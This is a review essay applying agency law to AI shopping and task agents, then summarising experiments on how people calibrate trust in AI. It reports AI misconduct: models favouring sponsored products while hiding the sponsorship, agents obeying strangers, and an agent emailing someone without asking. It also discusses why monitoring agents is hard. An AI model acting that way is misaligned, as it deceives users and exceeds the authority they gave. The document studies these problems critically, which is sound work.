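He breached his duty of obedience, which requires him to stay within his actual authority and follow lawful instructions. He also owes her a duty of care, which requires the competence and diligence normal for someone in his position. He would breach that duty if he bought a $180 printer that doesn't work with her computer. He also has to tell her what she would want to know, ideally before he buys a printer, such as that every decent one now costs more than $200.

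Loyalty is the broadest of these duties. The assistant must act for her benefit in everything connected with the task. He may not take a secret commission, help the shop against her or use her confidential information for his own purposes. He could breach this duty while staying within her limit. Suppose he buys a printer for $190 because the shop pays him $20, and passes over an identical one at $150. She may never find out that anything went wrong, because she has the printer she asked for at a price she said she would accept.

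### If the software is only a tool

None of this currently applies to software directly. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, which can be a company or government but must be able to hold rights and incur obligations. A comment to this rule treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, once compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

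On this view, the $900 order is the user's own act, as if she had placed it by mistake on the shop's website. The results are often the same as for a human assistant, but for different reasons.

| Situation | Human assistant | Software as her tool |
|---|---|---|
| The shop knows that an assistant is ordering but not about the limit | She probably owes $900, through apparent authority | She probably owes $900, because the order is hers |
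| The shop knows about the $200 limit | She owes nothing, unless she keeps the printer | She can probably cancel, because the shop knew of the mistake |
| She never allowed any shopping, but ignored the shop's warning | She may be liable by estoppel | Unclear, because she may not count as having used the tool to shop |
| She wants the extra $700 back | The assistant owes it to her | She needs a claim against the supplier, or a refund |

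The tool view is simpler for the shop, which doesn't have to ask who or what placed the order. Desai and Riedl say third parties should be protected because nobody would want to deal with an agent whose principal could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. That reason applies to both columns.

The user loses more when software is treated as a tool like a typewriter, because a tool owes its owner no loyalty and there is no longer a person who does. Comparing the agent's mistake to a typing slip also becomes less convincing as agents take over more of the decision. More careful typing can prevent a slip, but the user here could hardly have stated her limit more clearly.

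### Where Kolt doubts the usual remedies

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economics of principal-agent problems to work out what is likely to go wrong with software agents. Principal-agent problems arise when someone acting for you knows more than you do or wants something different. Kolt does not argue that courts should apply existing agency law to software unchanged.

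Hidden information causes trouble before and after the task. The user can't easily tell beforehand whether an agent will respect a price limit, and afterwards she may not learn that it overlooked a better printer. A human agent has a duty to tell her about such things. Kolt thinks a similar duty for software is reasonable in principle, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an agent "knows", let alone whether it reports this accurately.

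Agents cannot avoid using discretion. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed testing whether an AI system can make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, or how far the agent may go to win customers. Kolt suggests training agents to remain uncertain about what their users want so that the agents ask more often, though each question takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

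Human agents are disloyal mainly out of self-interest, and Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence of anything like self-interest in software. But a software agent can fail its user without being self-interested. It might use the user's confidential details to write personalised advertising or train a new model, and the companies that build the most advanced agents do so for profit.

People usually manage human agents with incentives, monitoring and sanctions. Kolt doubts that any of these will transfer easily.

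A share of the profits motivates a salesperson but not a program. Developers could perhaps build software that cared about its own money, but Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many failures also have nothing to do with motivation. For example, an agent that reads "under $200" as a limit on the monthly instalment would make the same mistake whatever its reward.

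Monitoring is difficult when an agent acts faster than its user can read or does work that she can't judge. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something circular in asking people to check systems designed to outperform people. Other agents could monitor instead, but they can fail in the same ways, and a failure would do more damage if people had become less careful because a monitor was in place.

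A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue him or ruin his reputation. She can't fine or shame a software agent, but she can stop using it, which may be expensive if her business depends on it.

These doubts matter more for the million-dollar task than for the printer. The user can check one price in a few seconds, and the agent's supplier responds to financial incentives even if the agent doesn't. Kolt himself wants developers and others to be liable for harm they could have prevented. He warns against simply copying the rule that ties a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs to her control over the agent, because companies could then escape liability by controlling their software less.

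### Limits built into the software

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, also reject a direct transfer of agency law, but they are more optimistic than Kolt about control. They treat the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask how engineers could achieve the same results by other means. For example, a human agent with a duty to report can easily fail to do so, but a developer can make software report every purchase, with little room for it to do otherwise.

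A software agent can buy from a shop through the shop's API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. The purchase goes through only if the shop accepts the request, and shops normally require an account and a valid means of payment. These requirements make erratic purchases less likely than some legal scholars fear.

But the shop's checks mainly establish whether it will be paid. If the user has a credit limit of $5,000, an order for $900 passes. To enforce her own instruction, she would need a control such as a card number that declines any charge of $200 or more. This would work even if the agent completely misread her.

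A card can't settle questions of implied authority, though, such as whether to pay $15 more for a printer that arrives before a deadline. Riedl and Desai compare this problem to value alignment in computer science, the attempt to make a system act on what people want when its stated objective is incomplete. They expect alignment training to improve how agents fill the gaps, but accept that an agent that doesn't understand the consequences of an action may still exceed its implied authority. They want research on when an agent should ask at the start what the user means, and when it should ask for confirmation just before it acts.

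Riedl and Desai note that if the purchase still goes wrong, the bank or card company can often reverse the payment when the user believes the agent exceeded its authority. That protects the user, but it may leave the shop with a loss that she would have borne under apparent authority.

Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have paid much less attention to third parties than lawyers have. A human agent who conceals that he is acting for someone becomes a party to the contract himself, which gives him a reason for openness that software lacks. They describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant might accept a booking from an agent that represents a regular customer but want to refuse the resellers, so it has to be able to tell them apart. Riedl and Desai would therefore train agents to disclose whom they act for, though they acknowledge that agency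 law encourages such disclosure without requiring it.

### Whose instructions count

Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that the companies that design, build and market an agent, which she calls shadow principals, also direct what it does, even while it is supposedly acting for the user. Their influence is persistent and extensive but incomplete, and users can't easily see it. Lee argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with shadow principals, but she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

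Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same model at different prices, and the agent picks the more expensive one. It may do so because that seller's stand on animal cruelty fits values the agent acquired in training, or perhaps because the platform running the agent has instructed it to favour certain sellers. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and has no reason to complain.

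Some evidence suggests that models will do this. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues that tested 23 language models on commercial recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The study also found that models concealed the sponsorship from users.

The rules developers publish about whose instructions their models should follow can be compared with the duty of loyalty. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Desai and Riedl report that the February 2025 version set out a "chain of command" in which the platform's instructions came first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. In an example that OpenAI marked as the right response, a shop's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own.

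There is nothing disloyal in that example if the assistant works for the shop. A human sales assistant would do the same, and few customers would think he worked for them. A conflict of loyalty arises when a company offers an agent as the user's own shopper and then instructs it to favour particular sellers. A human agent who served both sides would need informed consent from both, and a user can't give informed consent to instructions she has never seen.

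In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under this version, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. This is close to the Restatement's rule that a human agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants from her words and actions. A software agent that followed this approach would treat "under $200" as strong evidence of what the user wants, and would also recognise that she doesn't want a $199 printer if nobody sells cartridges for it.

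The firm boundaries are in themselves consistent with loyalty, since a human agent must also refuse unlawful orders. But "faithfulness to human intent" doesn't by itself determine whose intent prevails when the user wants the cheapest printer and the business that deploys the agent wants to sell a particular one. Agency law's duty of loyalty governs that conflict, and a principal can recover the secret profits of a human agent who breaches it. The Model Spec sets out how a company intends its models to behave. A user can judge the company against it but can't necessarily enforce it in court.

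### The case that the analogy fails

The most basic objection to treating software as a legal agent is that agency begins with assent on both sides and, as Desai and Riedl point out, a program doesn't consent to work for its user. In a 2001 article on electronic contracting, Anthony Bellia made the related argument that bots do what their programmers tell them to do without exercising judgement. Kolt replies that such descriptions no longer fit the technology, because current systems can deceive and manipulate people. That is a fair answer on judgement, but a program can have those abilities without having agreed to work for anyone.

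Shawn Bayern objects that much of agency law concerns the agent's own liability, and that these rules do not apply to software unless the law recognises it as a person. In the printer case, a shop that failed to show apparent authority could sue the human assistant, who had guaranteed his authority, but it would have no such claim against a program. Cheong and colleagues add that the threat of liability keeps human agents honest because they have money, a reputation and freedom to lose, while a software agent has none of these.

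Cheong and colleagues also argue that agents themselves can't meet the duties. A builder can usually estimate the price of a renovation, but agents can't reliably predict what a task will cost. In a study they cite, the amount of text a model processed, and so the bill, varied by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same coding task, and the models underestimated their own use when asked to predict it. On obedience, Cheong and colleagues point to agents that miss clear instructions and others that take orders from strangers because they can't verify who is giving them.

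This part of the case is weaker than the argument from assent. A careless or disobedient human agent is still an agent in law, but one who has breached a duty. On care, Cheong and colleagues argue more convincingly that nobody has established what a competent software agent does. Courts can compare a broker with other brokers because licensing, professional codes and earlier cases have built up a standard. Without a similar standard for software agents, a court would struggle to tell a breach from an error that even a good agent makes.

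Perhaps the company behind the software could be the legal agent instead, since it can consent and pay. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier, anonymous version of the paper, describes an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses software to pitch new authors to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent and would be responsible for everything the software did. But it could use its terms of service to narrow its duties and limit what it pays, and few authors would have the bargaining power to object.

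The same paper shows how easily a user can mistake whose agent she is dealing with. Someone who tells an airline's booking agent to find her a flight under $300 is a third party, because the software acts for the airline. The same would be true if the user had given her instruction to a shopping assistant on the printer shop's own website. The paper raises the concern that the word "agent" leads people to expect loyalty that nobody owes them.

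Complete loyalty to users might not be desirable. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve its user would become a henchman. This is a good reason to limit what users can order an agent to do, but it doesn't justify hiding a commission from them.

### Three risks and three kinds of liability

Gunther Teubner, who explained why people treat non-humans as actors, thinks lawyers are being too general when they ask whether software is a person or a tool. He distinguished three risks in *Digital Personhood?* (2018), and he and Anna Beckers matched each risk to its own form of liability in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

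The autonomy risk is that an agent makes a harmful decision of its own even though nobody who built or used it was at fault. The $900 order could be an example. Beckers and Teubner would make whoever deploys the agent liable for its wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The software would need only enough legal status for a court to treat the decision as the agent's. It would not need its own money because the deployer would pay, which partly answers Bayern's objection.

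It is less clear how courts would decide which of a software agent's acts its provider is liable for. Employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work, and Cheong and colleagues argue that the test for scope depends on human failings. Drunkenness, for instance, can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. Because software doesn't get drunk or run personal errands, *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that it is more natural to treat every deviation as within the scope, which would leave the provider fully responsible.

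The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that no one can separate their contributions. Suppose a user and her agent negotiate with a printer dealer, each rewriting the other's messages, and they make a false statement that neither would have made alone. Beckers and Teubner would treat the pair as a single enterprise and hold the people and companies behind it liable for what it does. It would be easier to hold Lee's shadow principals liable this way than under ordinary agency law, where courts look for one principal and one agent.

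The network risk comes from many systems reacting to one another. For example, thousands of buying agents might detect a shortage of printers and order early. The shops' pricing programs would raise prices in response, prompting still more orders, and a $150 printer could end up at $900 without any single decision having caused it. Since nobody is to blame, Beckers and Teubner propose that a collective fund pay for the harm. Victims would not have to trace the cause, but a developer whose agents made the shortage worse would have little reason to change them unless its contributions to the fund depended on the agents' behavior.

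## Experiments on how people form and revise expectations of AI

Agency law often depends on what someone could reasonably believe, such as whether a shop could reasonably believe that an assistant had authority to buy a $900 printer. Experiments can show what people actually come to believe about an AI system, and how much they change their minds when it gets something right or wrong.

In most of these experiments, the system gives an answer and the participant accepts or rejects it. The system rarely spends money or contacts anyone, so the results mainly show whether people expect it to be able to do a task. They show much less about whether people expect it to stay within the limits set for it.

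### Three tasks with one assistant

Suppose an agent has found a user good flights all year, and she now asks it for the first time to check the refund rules on a ticket. Its record with flights is only weak evidence of how well it will check refund rules.

For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recruited 240 American adults to work with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten items of each kind, for a total of 7,200 across all participants, and the researchers randomized the order of the tasks.

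Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next item right and how confident they were that they could do the task themselves. For each item, they either answered or let the assistant answer for them. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and gave new ratings.

Participants partly carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher (the coefficient was 0.30 or 0.43, depending on the statistical model). Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who knows nothing about an assistant's grammar can reasonably take its travel planning as a hint about how well its developers built it.

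It is also unclear how much of the 3 to 4 points is carryover. Some people are optimistic about AI whatever they see, and they would give high estimates at the end of one task and the start of the next even if the first estimate didn't influence the second. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the link nearly vanished (0.04, not statistically significant). But that method probably underestimates carryover. A participant who happened to start her second task too high would tend to end it high too, then start the third task lower than the second, which looks like the opposite of carryover.

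The random order gives cleaner evidence, because chance determined who had just seen the assistant do well. Each extra point of real accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting estimate by only 0.088 points. Participants who came from the picture questions therefore started about five points higher than those who came from grammar. The effect was small partly because participants' estimates had not fully caught up with the assistant's real accuracy by the end of a task.

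In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found a stronger version of the same tendency. People expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### Learning at half speed

To say that people learn too slowly, researchers need a standard for how fast they should learn. Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a belief about a success rate as a tally. A user with the belief Beta(7,3) thinks as if she had already seen the assistant succeed seven times and fail three times, so her estimate is 7/10, or 0.70. Every success she sees adds one to the first number, and every failure adds one to the second. After s successes and f failures, Beta(a,b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f), and the new estimate is

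(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Suppose this user watches the assistant do ten items and get four right. Her belief should become Beta(11,9), with a mean of 11/20, or 0.55. A user who updates at half speed moves only halfway from 0.70 to 0.55, to 0.625.

A small change in belief can be correct. Someone who starts from Beta(70,30) also has an estimate of 0.70, but she is much surer of it, so the same ten items should lower it only to 74/110, or about 0.67. To measure how firm each participant's belief was, the researchers therefore asked before each task what she would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. A user at Beta(7,3) should answer about 73 and 64. At Beta(70,30), both answers should be close to 70.

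Participants changed their minds in the right direction, but only about half as much as their own answers about how they would react implied they should (a slope of 0.47 to 0.52, where 1 would be fully Bayesian).

The true lag may be smaller, because many people struggle with hypothetical questions of this kind. The strictest quality check left 3,430 changes of belief to analyse, compared with 6,560 when the researchers filled in standard values for unusable answers. Random error in the remaining answers would make people look slower to revise their beliefs than they are.

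### A good first task and a poor second one

Slow learning and carryover together can make a user rely on an agent for a task she would do better herself. Suppose the user with the refund question finished her flight searches expecting the agent to be right 90% of the time, and her belief about its accuracy on refund rules starts at Beta(7,3), which has a mean of 70%. The agent reads refund rules correctly only 40% of the time, while she would get 60% right herself. She lets it answer as long as she thinks it is more accurate than she is.

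If the agent answers two in every five questions correctly from the start, a Bayesian user's estimate of its accuracy falls to 0.60 after five questions, and she takes over. A user who updates at half that speed takes over after 20 questions. The agent gets about six of the extra 15 right, while she would have got nine right herself.

Suppose the flight searches had gone badly and left her only 50% sure of the agent. Using the coefficient of 0.30, her initial confidence in it on refund rules would be 12 points lower, at 0.58, and she would never delegate them. That is the right decision here. But if the agent were excellent at refund rules, she would be making a mistake and might never find out, because she wouldn't see how the agent would have interpreted the rules she read herself. Participants in the experiment, by contrast, saw the assistant's answer even when they had answered themselves.

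Actual participants switched less sharply. An estimate 10 points higher raised the odds that they would let the assistant answer by about 20%, enough to move someone from a 50% chance to about 55%. Among participants with the same estimate of the assistant, those more confident in their own ability were less likely to hand over the item.

Outside the laboratory, users also rarely see the correct answer right after each task. A user may learn that the agent misread a refund rule only months later, when the airline refuses to pay. People probably learn even more slowly under those conditions, though this experiment can't show it.

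### From one answer to another

Nobody can test an agent on everything, so users generalise from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks used to test language models, on subjects from law to chemistry.

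When the researchers paired questions at random, most participants didn't change their estimate. To find more of the pairs that did change minds, the researchers trained a small language model to predict them. On average, the model predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, suggesting that failures change people's estimates more often than successes do. Participants may have generalised less here than in Biswas and colleagues' experiment because they saw one answer instead of ten.

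Vafa and colleagues also show how a better model can leave its user worse off. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. A user who sees the weaker model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. When she sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, she assumes it can do the simpler kind too and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she has equal numbers of each, a third of the answers are wrong.

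Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models by comparing what people would expect of each model with how it performed. If users were willing to rely on a model whenever they were more than 50% sure of it, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. If users had to be 99% sure, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. The evidence is thin, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% level. The expectations also came from the small predictive model, not directly from participants.

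### Mistakes a person would not make

People often consider a task's difficulty when they generalise from someone's performance on it. Suppose strong students solve 99% of easy maths problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. A weak student is then 20 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one, so a teacher is right to worry more when a student fails an easy problem.

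The same reasoning works for an AI system only if problems that are hard for people are also hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, and the share of people who failed a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would fail it.

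Participants, however, expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people. For every 10 points by which a problem was harder for people, participants lowered their prediction for ChatGPT by 3.2 points, about half the 6.5 points by which they lowered it for another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this tendency to judge AI by what people find difficult "human projection".

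In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. For half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 34% of this group ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem. The researchers described the AI to the other half as a "black box", and only 15% of that group ended up choosing it for both. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result supports Donald Norman's worry in 1997 that human features would give people false expectations of agents.

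Projection can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some answers were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others were odder, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Parents had rated both kinds equally useless, but 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd ones. Few in either group went on to use it (3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 and 6 people).

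Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, mostly did not find the same pattern with money at stake, though they had expected to. They showed 577 participants ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, which participants paid only if they had bid at least that much, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them.

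More errors led to lower bids, with averages of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Errors on easy diagrams reduced bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, in a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. This may be another case where trust and reliance don't change together, as Lee and See warned.

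The bids also fit the finding that people update slowly. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.45 per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only six. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

Odd mistakes may or may not matter more than ordinary ones, probably depending on the setting. An answer about baby food suggests the chatbot didn't understand the question at all, but a botched diagram with three boxes may look much like one with seven. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange patterns of error as long as they can easily learn them.

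### Descriptions and tone of voice

People have expectations of a system before they see it do anything. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants' starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Participants who knew more about AI also gave slightly higher starting estimates.

Suppliers can influence these expectations through the metaphors they use to describe a system. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) found that metaphors suggesting high competence drew more people to try a system, but people rated it better after using it if the metaphor had suggested low competence. A supplier that calls its travel-booking agent an "expert consultant" rather than a "trainee" might therefore get more first bookings but also more disappointed users.

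Khadpe and colleagues asked how people judged the system, while Biswas and colleagues asked participants to predict accuracy. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with the carryover that Biswas and colleagues found, where a high estimate led to another high estimate. A user can keep expecting good work from an agent and, because of that expectation, be more annoyed by poor work.

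Descriptions can also change what people think a system is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a study that asked about 40 mental capacities. People who believe an agent has intentions may blame it more readily when it oversteps, though the study didn't test this.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people's reliance on a model depended on how confident it appeared. Adjusting their reliance this way helps people if the model is right more often when it says "this ticket is refundable" than when it says "I think this ticket is refundable". When expressions of doubt are reliable in this sense, they can improve people's accuracy and even their trust.

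But the wording has not always been reliable. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes research that found models writing in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty. One explanation is that developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer confident ones. Newer models may do better, but a user who sees only the sentence about her ticket can't tell whether its confident wording makes it more likely to be true.

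Sources and explanations also have mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. Explanations can make people rely on advice more without improving their decisions. A user who sees a link to the airline's refund policy may feel that she has checked the answer even though she hasn't opened the link.

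### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015, well before chatbots became common, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when its forecasts were better than a person's. They called this algorithm aversion. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a study of how people rely on AI, cites later work in which Dietvorst and colleagues found that this aversion was weaker when people had even a little control over the algorithm.

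Other experiments, however, found that people are more likely to follow the same advice if it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) explains that Jennifer Logg and colleagues called this "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. Experts in the subject were less inclined to favor the algorithm's advice.

Both findings can be true, because a person may prefer an algorithm's advice at first and then turn against it when it fails, particularly if failures change minds more than successes do. The task also matters. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, by Xin Qin and colleagues, who propose that people ask whether AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task requires treating them as individuals. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable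 and see no need for personal treatment. By this account, a user might let an agent compare fares but not choose a wedding present.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would be less favourable than about 58% of responses to the alternative. The paper also concludes that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. The 2015 result is therefore a poor guide to how someone who uses an agent every day will react to its next mistake.

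Like Biswas and colleagues' experiment, most studies of aversion and appreciation are limited to advice that people can accept or reject. Biswas and colleagues chose this design so that each answer would be clear evidence. Anthis and colleagues think it is unclear how far findings about older algorithms apply to how people work with AI now, including with agents that change large documents and codebases.

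Findings from experiments on AI advice may not apply to agents that act for people. A person can reject bad advice, but a user may not learn about an agent's purchase until she sees her bank statement. An agent can also competently do something she never allowed, and an estimate of its accuracy from 0 to 100 doesn't capture that disappointment. Participants who stand to lose a few cents may also react differently from someone who has experienced a real failure.

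### Repairing trust after a failure

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as anything a system does to raise a person's trust after doing something that lowered it. The paper also cites a 2022 review of experiments with robots, which found no consistent effects. More recent studies have found somewhat clearer effects, at least for simple errors.

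Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, had a chatbot misunderstand participants or fail to understand them at all. Trust was higher afterwards if the chatbot apologised, explained the error or offered alternatives than if it did nothing. Asking participants questions didn't help, perhaps because it left the repair to them. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but disagreed about what kind of apology was appropriate when a chatbot had made something up.

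Explanations also seem to help with robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust recovered to an average score of 7.89, close to its level before the failure, when the robot explained itself, and to 6.21 when it didn't. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that a robot's expressive apology improved how participants felt about the interaction, but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. That seems sensible, because an apology is little evidence that the robot has improved. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to try again, compared with 63% after two.

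A chatbot's manner can soften the effect of a failure even if the chatbot has fixed nothing. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) asked 132 students in Shanghai to invest virtual coins over seven rounds on the advice of a chatbot, which a research assistant secretly operated. The researchers arranged losses in the fourth and sixth rounds. The chatbot spoke either as an equal and a friend or as a servant who called the participant "master". Participants kept their investments steadier with the friend, although Mou and colleagues had expected losses to hurt trust in the friend more, since a friend's failure might feel like a betrayal.

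They describe friendship as a buffer, but the friend protected no better against losses than the servant did. Studies of trust repair usually measure whether trust recovers and rarely check whether the recovery is warranted. If an agent misreads a refund rule and apologises warmly but is just as likely to misread the next one, restoring the user's trust makes it less well calibrated.

The kind of failure the system is apologising for also matters. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* draws on research about people to argue that explanations suit failures of competence, while failures of integrity need something else. It adds that algorithms' errors are typically failures of competence. That claim is reasonable for a financial forecast, but less so for an agent that emails a conference organiser without asking.

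*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing such a case. A human or robotic partner let the participant down, then explained either that it had made an error or that it had chosen its route despite the risk. Participants regained their belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity when it admitted an error, but only in its ability when it said it had made a choice. The results were the same for human and robotic partners. If they carry over to software agents, a user who hears why her agent wrote to the organiser may accept that it writes good emails but still not want it to send any.

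## Experiments in which an agent acts for the participant

In a few newer studies, the agents acted for the participant instead of only giving advice. For example, they exchanged currency, emailed a professor or sold a bicycle. Participants had to consider which steps the agent could take alone and whether it would get them right.

### Approving a plan that looks right

Many agents write a plan before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reading the plan first helps users. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as buying a currency.

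About half of the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it. Separately, about half could check each action and approve, correct or replace it, while for the rest the agent continued without review. This produced four groups of about 60. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

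The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was good and three for which it was flawed. The table covers the group that could not change anything. The trust figures are derived from the calibration scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Agent's plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
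| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones.

The currency task shows that a plan can cover the whole request and still fail when the agent carries it out. The request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan listed both trades as sub-steps of one main step, but the agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never made the other trade. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a participant who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing.

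This trap is partly a product of the experiment, since many agents can take several actions to complete one step. The trip to Japan is a more general example. The plan was good, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out.

He and colleagues conclude that people's trust was well calibrated for good plans and poorly calibrated for flawed ones. This conclusion depends on their scoring rule, which counted participants as calibrated if they trusted a plan the researchers had rated 5 out of 5, or distrusted any other plan. By this rule, most participants were wrong to trust the credit card plan, which worked 78% of the time, and right to trust the Japan plan, which almost never worked. It seems fairer to score the answers against the outcome, since that was what the question was about. Calibration would still be poor, because trust stayed between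 79% and 94% while success ranged from 0% to 98%.

Trust in a plan correlated more strongly with how risky the task felt (−0.29) than with the plan's quality (0.06). Even the weak correlation with quality may partly reflect risk, because all three flawed plans were for tasks that pilot participants had considered riskier.

Participants who could intervene did not do much better. Across all six tasks, success was 54% for those who could change nothing and 56% for those who could change everything. Editing the plan raised success on the currency trades from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but people also spoiled good plans. Success with the alarms was 75% and 82% in the two groups that could edit the plan, compared with 95% and 89% in the two that couldn't. Checking each action raised success on the Japan trip, where the agent's itinerary was wrong, from about 5% to about 22%. Neither editing the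 plan nor checking each action improved calibration.

Participants learned more from seeing what the agent had done than from reading what it planned to do. In the group that could not change anything, 89% trusted the agent's plan in the currency task. After seeing the execution, 52% still trusted it, even though one of the two trades was missing.

Participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, so they had little reason to check carefully. Current models would avoid many of the agent's errors, which makes reading each plan less necessary but may also make people less alert to the remaining flaws.

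### Wanting to be asked before an email goes out

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied the complaint that an agent does too much. They had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send email. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

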